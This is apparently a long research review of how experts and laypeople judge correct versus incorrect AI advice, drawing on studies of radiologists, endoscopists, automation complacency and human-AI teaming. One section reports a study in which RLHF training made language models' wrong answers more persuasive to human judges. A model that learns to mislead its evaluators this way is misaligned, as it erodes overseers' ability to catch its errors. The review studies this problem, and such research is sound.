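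Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for at most about 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But in the cases where these were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning group no longer did better than the list group, scoring 94.0% against 95.8%.

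The list may have done badly because its five diagnoses looked complete, which discouraged radiologists from thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong, yet radiologists mostly gave the first one across those seven cases.

The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's errors but were still less accurate than GPT-4. After rejecting a diagnosis, they had to come up with another one, whereas rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. For every 20 cases, they rejected about one correct diagnosis and three incorrect ones. Since they were less accurate than GPT-4 overall, they can have found the right diagnosis for at most about half of the errors they rejected.

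### Why the two radiology experiments seem to disagree

Spitzer and colleagues compared advice with and without reasoning, whereas Song's team gave reasons with every suggestion and compared good reasons with poor ones. Reasoning could therefore help on average, and an unusually persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis could still do harm.

The models also differed in how often they were wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it reasoned step by step, so the 30% acceptance rate for wrong advice depends heavily on those four. If none of the four wrong answers came with a strong argument, the experiment could not have revealed the problem. Song's weaker model was wrong in about 73 of 100 cases, so readers had many more chances to see a convincing mistake.

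The answer format may also have mattered. Song's readers chose from a list, so a wrong suggestion was always one of the options listed as plausible. Spitzer's radiologists wrote their own diagnoses and could replace a suggestion with a diagnosis of their own. The radiologists' greater experience may also have helped, though Spitzer's results were similar for those with more and less than 12 years in the field.

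In both experiments, good reasons increased experts' acceptance of correct advice, but there was no evidence in either that experts rejected more wrong advice with these reasons than they did without any. Similarly, in one experiment with dermatologists, explanations slightly increased agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right.

### Training on human approval

Wrong answers can be persuasive partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. If the judges miss an error, training can reward it.

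*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people could judge whether models' answers were correct before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using models that are now old. On questions about a text, people misjudged 42.9% of answers before the training and 58.5% after it. With a more general training signal, the rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and on programming tasks it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training made answers more convincing but not more often correct, and people accepted many more of the wrong ones.

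An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. If half of the answers were correct, people must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were worse than chance at telling them apart. If most of the answers were wrong, people could have reached the same error rate by accepting almost everything. The study compared the model before and after training, not with the people judging it, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between the model and its judges.

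The effect resembles the one expected when an improving AI makes errors only on cases that experts also get wrong. Here the training removes errors that people notice and leaves those they miss, so checking becomes harder even if accuracy stays the same. The effect depends on how good the training signal is. When the researchers trained a model with a more accurate signal, it misled people far less often. Training on tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as writing code that has to pass tests, should carry less of this risk.

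### Education experts and planted errors

An experiment outside medicine measured how often experts objected to correct AI output and how often to incorrect output. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The instructions told them to verify the AI's output and not to copy it, but did not mention that the researchers had changed some scores by at least two points.

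The experts gave a wrong score a lower agreement rating than a correct one 77% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.77). They clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

The doctors missed more than half of the errors partly because they were reluctant to object. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but would also have objected to 29% of the correct scores. The share of errors they caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% of those that were two points off to 55% of those that were four points off.

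The AI was about as accurate as the median expert, so this case doesn't show how well experts can check an AI that is far more accurate than they are. The errors were also large, and the researchers kept only those that a viewer could verify from the video. The experts had already scored each video, so they could compare their own scores with the AI's. If the researchers changed the AI's scores but not its reasons, any mismatch between the two would have been another clue.

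AI advice is harder to check when it draws on knowledge the expert lacks, as one unaltered comment shows. In it, the AI pointed out that a biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the video's explanation, and one reported lacking the knowledge to judge it. If the AI had been wrong, the experts would have had little basis for objecting.

Recognising an error also rarely led the experts to change their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who rejects a wrong score has no reason to change her own, so anyone looking only at the revisions would have missed most of what the experts noticed.

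### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors who can't judge an AI's answer by its reasoning might still learn from patient outcomes whether to trust the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups had the same recovery rates.

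| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labelled hardly sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effect, highly sensitive patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effect, hardly sensitive patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
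| True effect on the same scale | 50 | 0 |

The physicians kept following the labels and ended up believing them. In the first experiment, each physician left untreated about 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label, which would mean about seven fewer recoveries. In the second, they thought a useless drug was considerably effective. They saw many treated patients recover but seem not to have compared them with the untreated patients, who recovered just as often.

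Part of this is understandable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told the physicians that the AI was untested, and following an established classification is usually sensible. Each physician also saw only a few dozen treated patients, so recovery rates in the two groups could easily have differed by 14 percentage points by chance. But chance differences would have favoured each label equally often, so they would not explain why the physicians on average rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients labelled highly sensitive.

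The experiments did not test whether physicians can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because none of the labels carried any information and the physicians never had a chance to accept good advice. The advice was also only a label, without the reasons a language model would give. The physicians failed to correct their trust based on outcomes, even though they saw every result immediately. In practice, a doctor may wait months to learn whether an AI's diagnosis was right, or never find out.

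## When AI errors become rare: experiments on vigilance

Most of the experts in the studies so far worked with an AI whose accuracy was fixed. Differences between those studies may therefore come from the people or the task rather than the AI's accuracy. A cleaner test keeps the people and the task the same and changes how often the machine fails. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the early 1990s, mostly with lay volunteers, to study complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine because it usually works.

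### Watching an automated system for failures

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that drifted out of range. When the system missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

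Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the automation always caught 14 of them (87.5%), for others it always caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two levels. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable, but also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

Participants stayed alert when the automation was unpredictable. After four blocks, those with alternating automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose automation stayed at one level of reliability caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether that level was high (two misses per block) or low (seven).

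That null result is weak evidence because people differ in how complacent they become and, if the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each constant level. MITRE (2021) describes an experiment with 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency scale were worse at monitoring an automated system.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it alternated. But when they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. They could evidently recognise a failure, so under the heavier workload they probably weren't paying enough attention to the gauges. It is unclear what they attended to instead,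 because in the 1992 experiment the participants who missed more failures were no better at steering or managing fuel.

Monitoring seems to get worse when failures become much rarer. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, with automation about as reliable as real equipment. They also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose and as people gained experience with the system. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) found that people who trusted the automation more were worse at monitoring it. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots and also found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

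These findings are mostly detection rates, and we can't tell from these alone whether people lost the ability to distinguish a failure from normal operation. Detection could fall because people look at a gauge less often, which gives them less evidence and lowers their sensitivity (d′), or because they look just as often but wait for a larger deviation, which only raises their threshold. A gauge is also easier to check than a diagnosis, since anyone who looks can see that the pointer is out of range.

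### Why people miss rare targets

Radiologists and airport screeners look for things that are rarely there. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* proposes it as one reason why breast screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers.

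If we treat the AI's errors as the targets, the effect implies that people will miss a larger share of them as the AI improves. This rise in misses could come from a shift in response bias or from a loss of discrimination. Suppose a searcher with a d′ of 3 misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on about 6% of the displays without a target. If her misses rise to 30% only because she has become more reluctant to report a target, her false alarms will fall to about 0.7%. If her misses rise to 30% but her false alarms stay at about 6%, her d′ has dropped to about 2.

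*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% CI 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity fell by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (95% CI −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, did not differ reliably from novices.

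The threshold shift is probably smaller than reported, because smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The sensitivity results varied between studies but showed no such pattern. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* did find lower sensitivity when targets were rare, but the change was tiny compared with the threshold shift.

Rarity by itself seems to make people less willing to object to advice, without making them worse at telling correct advice from incorrect. But researchers normally keep targets equally difficult no matter how rare they are, whereas an improving AI's remaining errors may also be harder for experts to spot.

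Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each display whether they had been right, presumably because they kept seeing how rare the targets were. In several realistic tasks, including one in which experts looked for cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback. People who classify single items without feedback can even shift the other way and start counting borderline items as members of the rare category. A doctor who seldom learns whether the AI was right may therefore accept its advice less readily than these laboratory results suggest, or may even begin to object to sound advice.

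### Mammograms at two levels of cancer prevalence

The breast screening experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also allows a comparison between reading mammograms when cancer is common and when it is rare. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer. The mammograms came from a Swedish screening programme, so the researchers knew what the original radiologists had decided years earlier, when few of the women they saw had cancer. The d′ and c below are calculated from the published counts and describe how well readers separated women with cancer from healthy women, not how well they separated right advice from wrong.

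| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Experiment without AI, half with cancer | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Experiment with AI, half with cancer | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The original radiologists were far more reluctant to suspect cancer, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. Nobody had told the radiologists in the experiment how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed.

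The original radiologists' d′ was also higher, but that comparison is unfair. They were different people, and they could see a woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she reported, which participants in the experiment could not. Their decisions also helped determine who counted as having cancer, because a woman they recalled was more likely to be diagnosed within the two-year follow-up.

When the readers used the AI, their threshold moved towards the AI's own, which its operators had set for ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that such a shift can be useful, unlike a general rise in mistakes from relying on the AI too much. The readers also spent 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21. They may have checked less carefully or remembered some images from six weeks earlier.

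The experiment doesn't show whether readers miss more of the AI's errors when cancer is rare, because they used the AI only with the set of mammograms in which half showed cancer.

### A simulated second reader

Wolfe's laboratory has varied prevalence in experiments with a simulated AI, though the participants were lay volunteers judging coloured shapes. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration of one experiment in the series, describes the task. People decide whether an array of shapes is "bad" from its predominant colour. The AI, acting as a second reader, then signals if it disagrees, and they can change their answer. In earlier experiments, people did better with the second reader than alone when half of the arrays were bad, but significantly worse when 10% were.

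That is surprising, because the AI was probably more accurate when bad arrays were rare. With the settings in the registration (a d′ of 2.2 and a threshold of 0.5), it would be right about 84% of the time when half of the arrays were bad and 92% of the time when 10% were. But its "bad" verdicts would be right 93% of the time in the first case and only 60% in the second, and less often still when they contradicted the person. People who had learned to trust an accurate AI could easily have given these verdicts too much weight.

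The registered experiment was a follow-up in which 12 people would work at four prevalences from 10% to 90%. Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, lists the experiment's results as posted in January 2026. Even a clear result would not show how specialists perform, and their knowledge of the cases is the main reason to keep them involved.

### Raising the AI's accuracy

No experiment seems to have tested experts with an AI at several levels of accuracy and reported how much correct and incorrect advice they accepted at each level. Schlicker and colleagues only lowered their heart-sound AI's accuracy, and did so within one session, so their experiment tests whether people notice a failing system.

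The nearest experiment with professionals is by Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. It had 181 recruiters review 44 résumés, some of them with a better AI than others. Dell’Acqua's argument is that people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy from the paper's results:

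| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Collins objects that recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little, because they would have reached 85% accuracy by copying it. They must have replaced correct advice with a wrong decision at least 10% of the time. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The recruiters did significantly worse with the better AI only on a measure that took their confidence into account, and that difference was barely significant. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed in several words besides the stated accuracy, so the wording could have caused the difference.

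The recruiters could have reached these accuracy figures whether or not they could tell good advice from bad. Those with the better AI would have scored 74.4% by accepting 85% of its advice regardless of whether it was right, which is a d′ of 0. They would have scored the same by accepting 80% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, which is a d′ of about 0.7.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested three levels of accuracy, but with graduate students. Eighteen students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, using a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the system's output was only "danger" or "safe", the student and system together had a d′ for finding forbidden items that was about 70%, 41% and 11% higher, respectively, than the system alone. Zhou concludes that people add less as automation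 improves.

Most of that decline would occur even if the students contributed the same independent information at every level. By the formula of Steyvers and colleagues, they would then raise d′ by 70%, 32% and 15%, close to what Zhou found. The results give little sign that the students stopped paying attention. However, with only six people at each level, the study could have missed a moderate loss of vigilance. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the system, and that student may have overruled it badly.

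A system that reported its confidence in four grades instead of two did not help the students at the highest level. Their d′ was 1.87, well below the system's 2.56.

Other recent experiments measure effort or willingness to use an AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that online fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw, then measured how much they would bid to use the AI.

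### Why frequent errors in the laboratory may flatter experts

In many of the experiments with doctors, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. Someone who sees an error every few minutes has good reason to keep checking. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to AI advice, people would catch 93% of the errors when half of the advice was wrong, but only 70% when 1% was wrong.

Experiments can differ from practice more than the AI's overall accuracy suggests. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The table shows how often the AI used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues would be wrong if four in 1,000 women had cancer, assuming it still detected the same share of cancers and cleared the same share of healthy women.

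| | Half of women have cancer | 4 in 1,000 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong when it flags a mammogram | 5% | 93% |
| AI wrong when it does not | 24% | 0.13% |

In the experiment, about one in four of the mammograms the AI didn't flag came from a woman with cancer, so radiologists had good reason to look at them closely. In ordinary screening the figure would be about one in 770, and a radiologist could go for weeks without reading a mammogram in which the AI had missed a cancer. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many of these cancers radiologists would catch in ordinary screening.

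In ordinary screening, nearly all of the AI's flags would be false alarms, so radiologists may become too dismissive of them rather than too trusting. *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* (Radiology Business) reports that in the screening of nearly 55,000 women, radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human reader's opinion than the AI's, although the AI detected more cancers.

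Experiments could also understate how careful experts are at work, since participants know their mistakes won't harm patients. But experiments rarely last long enough to show the slow decline in vigilance that Bailey and Scerbo saw with growing experience, so they could also overstate how careful experts are.

Hospitals can't easily detect complacency by counting how often doctors agree with the AI. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to a radiologist who accepted 99 out of 100 results from an AI that was right 95% of the time. Yet an expert with a d′ of 1.68 who set her threshold for accepting advice to get as many cases right as possible would accept nearly 99% of that AI's advice. To distinguish her from a colleague who has stopped checking the AI's results, the hospital would have to look at which results each of them rejected.

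## Does discrimination fall as the AI pulls ahead? Comparing the studies

No experiment has given the same experts increasingly accurate AI advice, so the next best evidence comes from comparing studies with different gaps between the AI's accuracy and people's. Berger and colleagues have the largest collection of suitable data, with ten datasets containing 41,809 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two of the datasets, and endoscopists judged polyps in two more. In the other six, laypeople judged hotel, beer or book reviews, news headlines, possible deepfake videos, or whether an offender would be arrested again.

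Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled rates imply a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were not much better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They also imply a response bias (c) of 0.63, which means people were reluctant to accept either kind.

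Their true d′ may be somewhat higher. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although nobody had rejected the AI's advice. This probably happened most often on easy cases that the AI got right, which would lower the acceptance rate more for correct advice than for incorrect advice.

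### A better AI or less accurate people?

Berger and colleagues plot d′ and c for each dataset in order of accuracy gap, but they do not report the values or test for a trend. For four datasets, we can calculate how well people could have checked the AI by comparing its answers with their own. If h is the people's accuracy, A is the AI's accuracy and D is the share of cases on which they disagree, then people are right in (h + A − D)/(2A) of the cases the AI gets right and (h + D − A)/(2(1 − A)) of those it gets wrong.

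| Dataset | People | Accuracy alone | AI accuracy | Disagreements | d′ from unaided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Laypeople | 88% | 84% | 22% | 2.1 |
| Beer reviews | Laypeople | 82% | 84% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions (Chanda and colleagues) | Dermatologists | 66% | 80% | 33% | 0.5 |
| Hotel reviews | Laypeople | 51% | 87% | 49% | 0.0 |

As the AI's accuracy lead over people grows from −4 to 36 percentage points, d′ falls from about 2 to zero. But the AI is about equally accurate in every row, so the lead grows mainly because the people are less accurate. Those who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were practically guessing, so their own answers would not have helped them check any AI, however accurate it was.

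Seeing the AI's answers did not help participants much in telling which ones were correct. In one condition of the hotel experiment, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants agreed with it 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted 79% of its correct answers and 74% of its incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.2.

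A fairer test keeps the task and the AI the same and compares people of different ability, since weaker performers face a larger gap between their own accuracy and the AI's. Berger and colleagues did this with five datasets, dividing people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. They found no systematic differences in discrimination or response bias between high and low performers. This is evidence against the idea that a larger gap by itself makes people worse at judging advice, but it isn't strong evidence, because some people land in the top or bottom third by luck, so the groups differ less in skill than their scores suggest.

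### Clinicians who answered before seeing the advice

We can make a more direct comparison using the counts that Campagner and colleagues published for their clinical datasets. The clinicians always answered first, so we can calculate discrimination both on all cases and on only those where they disagreed with the AI. The AI was simulated in every row except the one for spinal X-rays.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI accuracy | d′ on all cases | d′ in disagreements |
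|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 1.59 | 0.34 |

Across all cases, discrimination was clearly lower where the AI was further ahead, but there was no such pattern in disagreements. In the three endoscopy tasks (bleeding risk, small-bowel inflammation and ulcerative colitis), which come from a single project with 274 professionals, d′ in disagreements was highest where the AI had its largest lead.

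The ECG readers show that the two measures can give different results. Before they saw any advice, they agreed with 71% of the AI's correct answers and 67% of its incorrect ones. This is close to chance, because their errors overlapped heavily with the AI's. Yet when they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 41% of its correct advice and only 14% of its incorrect advice. Most of the AI errors they accepted were mistakes they had already made themselves, and they switched from a correct answer to the AI's incorrect one in only a few cases.

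The readers saw only 20 ECGs, and the spinal X-ray study was even smaller. The clinicians' accuracy also varied more between tasks than the AI's did, so here too a large gap between the two partly reflects how hard clinicians found the task.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

If people use advice this poorly, one alternative is to withhold it. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found the method up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

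Across the ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It did better in every dataset, though by only 0.3 points for beer reviews. Low performers gained most, improving by 8 points over advice, compared with 1.9 for high performers. The procedure required a second opinion on 20% to 49% of cases. These results come from a simulation that combined answers people had already given, so nobody has shown how tiebreakers would behave if they knew that every case they saw was disputed.

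The tiebreakers were hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | People given advice | Second person, no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues say that advice does worse than the tree because people do not discriminate well enough and do not take enough advice. Judging by the pooled rates, taking too little advice seems to explain most of the difference. In every 100 cases, the AI rightly disagreed with the first person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People given advice settled 17.5 of these 34 disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers settled 21.0. If the advised people had kept their own d′ but been as ready to side with the AI as the tiebreakers were, they would have settled 20.7 correctly, an increase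 equal to about nine tenths of the difference between the two groups.

Poor discrimination does explain why neither group could improve much on the AI. Anyone who sided with the AI in all 34 disagreements would also have got 21 right. A person with the tiebreakers' d′ would have got only 21.6 right even with the best possible threshold. The researchers' signal detection model correctly predicts which method did better in 37 of 41 comparisons. But they gave it the observed acceptance rates, so this result mostly confirms the arithmetic and can't show which of their two reasons matters more.

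The tree also stops being useful if the AI gets far enough ahead. Suppose each person is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions and everyone's errors are independent. Two people can then outvote the AI, and this improves accuracy only if

AI accuracy < p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The right-hand side is how often two people who agree are right. For people who are right 80% of the time, it is 94.1%, so an AI that is right 95% of the time would do better alone. If people tend to share errors, they are right less often when they agree, and the limit is lower. The hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, were also the only dataset in which advice with explanations sometimes beat the tree.

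### Why people and AI together do worse when the AI is better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations (95% CI 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations (95% CI 0.37 to 0.71).

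Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023). The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Each group had only 22 to 25 people.

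The explanation is plausible, but scoring below the AI doesn't show that people discriminated badly. The hotel reviewers would have scored 69% if they had accepted 91% of the AI's answers regardless of quality, which is a d′ of 0. They would have scored the same if they had accepted 80% of its correct answers and 61% of its incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6. In the second case, they would have had some ability to spot errors but rejected a lot of good advice.

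The pattern across experiments could arise even if discrimination were the same in all of them. The expert in the earlier example was right 80% of the time and, when she disagreed with the AI, accepted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its incorrect advice. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she would reach 81.1% accuracy, slightly better than either alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would reach 84.5%, well below the AI's own accuracy, because she would still reject 66% of its correct advice when they disagreed, and there would be more correct advice to reject.

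The two examples from Cabrera's experiment have the same weakness as the comparison of hotel and beer reviews. The AI was no better at hotels than at birds, so the contrast shows what happens when people are less skilled, but isn't direct evidence of what happens when an AI improves.

Newer results for generative AI are similar on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse the studies. In the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without outliers. People gained more from using the AI when it was stronger than they were, but that would happen even if they accepted its advice without judging whether it was correct.

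People working with an AI can do better than the AI alone even when it is much more accurate than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, yet people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People can give a language model more information or ask it to clarify, so they may have improved its answers as well as picking out the good ones.

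### The professional cases side by side

The table below covers the experiments with professionals and two studies of routine decisions. Its figures for Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopists are more precise than the published totals alone allow, because they also use Campagner and colleagues' counts. According to those counts, the endoscopists adopted about 77% of the correct advice they had first disagreed with. Combined with the earlier totals for all disagreements, this implies that they adopted about 54% of the incorrect advice they had first disagreed with.

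| Study | Cases counted | Experts alone | AI accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d′ | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberi, polyps | Disagreements | 80% | 87% | 77% | 54% | 0.6 | Natural |
| Van der Zander, polyps | Disagreements | 69% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 0.3 | Natural |
| Roser, Barrett's oesophagus | Disagreements | 69% | 85% | 36% | 29% | 0.2 | Natural |
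| Maron, melanoma | Disagreements | 65% | 82% | 46% | 39% | 0.2 | Natural |
| Maron, melanoma | All | 65% | 82% | 82% | 66% | 0.5 | Natural |
| Chanda (2024), melanoma | All | 66% | 81% | 80% | 63% | 0.5 | Natural |
| Spitzer, GPT-4 with reasoning | All | Below the AI | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8–2.1 | Natural |
| Physicians in Pakistan, GPT-4o | All | Not measured | 50% | About 90% | At most 38% | At least 1.6 | Planted |
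| Dratsch, most experienced readers | All | Not measured | 70% | 82% | At most 55% | At least 0.8 | Planted |
| Dratsch, least experienced readers | All | Not measured | 70% | 80% | At most 80% | At least 0.0 | Planted |
| Micocci, general practitioners | All | 57% | 80% | 75% | At most 78% | At least −0.1 | Planted |
| De-Arteaga, child welfare | "Mandatory" labels | Not measured | Not measured | 66–75% | 57% | 0.2–0.5 | Technical fault |
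| Agarwal, chest X-rays | – | AI better than 78% of radiologists | – | Not reported | Not reported | – | Natural |
| Angelova, bail | – | AI better than 90% of judges | – | Unobservable | Unobservable | – | Natural |

In the rows for disagreements, d′ seems to fall as the gap widens, from 0.6 at 7 percentage points to 0.2 or 0.3 at 16 or 17. But three of the four studies have almost the same gap, so this is a comparison of one study with three. Reverberi's figure may also be too high because the endoscopists read every video twice.

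The rows for all cases show no consistent decline in d′. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning had a much higher d′ than the dermatologists, although GPT-4 was also more accurate than the radiologists. The rows for planted errors give only lower limits for d′, so they are not much help in judging whether it declines.

### Other differences between the studies

The radiologists with GPT-4 probably did well partly because they could name any diagnosis, which makes wrong advice easier to spot than when choosing between two, as the dermatologists did. The aneurysm readers, who reached a d′ of 2.6 or more, had a marked vessel to inspect. Differences between tasks like these are larger than any effect of the accuracy gap suggested by the table.

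The AI's displayed confidence matters too. Li and Steyvers kept an AI's accuracy at 66% and found that people were more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence was more informative. In the beer-review experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people saw the AI's confidence and learned after each review whether they had been right. They got 89% right with the AI and 82% alone, while the AI got 84%. The people who judged hotel reviews saw no confidence scores, so the two datasets differ in more than the accuracy gap.

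What people are told about the AI's accuracy can also change how often they follow its advice. In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the AI's answers were right 61.9% of the time, while those who also read that it was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. Even people who were falsely told that the AI was only 50% accurate followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

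The effect of expertise is hard to separate from the effect of the accuracy gap between the AI and the person, because the gap is usually larger for less experienced people. Experience by itself seemed to protect the mammogram readers from wrong advice, but not the endoscopists.

Mistakes in the answer key can make discrimination seem to fall as the AI becomes more accurate, even when it stays the same. For example, an expert might accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice however accurate the AI is, which is a true d′ of 1.1, while the key is wrong in a random 2% of yes-or-no cases.

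| AI's true accuracy | Apparent errors that are really the key's mistakes | Expert's apparent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |

Errors in the answer key can make an unchanged expert seem to get worse as the AI improves, because a growing share of the "wrong" advice she accepts is actually right. A panel's mistakes can have the opposite effect if the experts share them, as in the chest X-ray study. Measuring discrimination with an AI that is right 99% of the time would require an answer key with far fewer errors than the AI makes.
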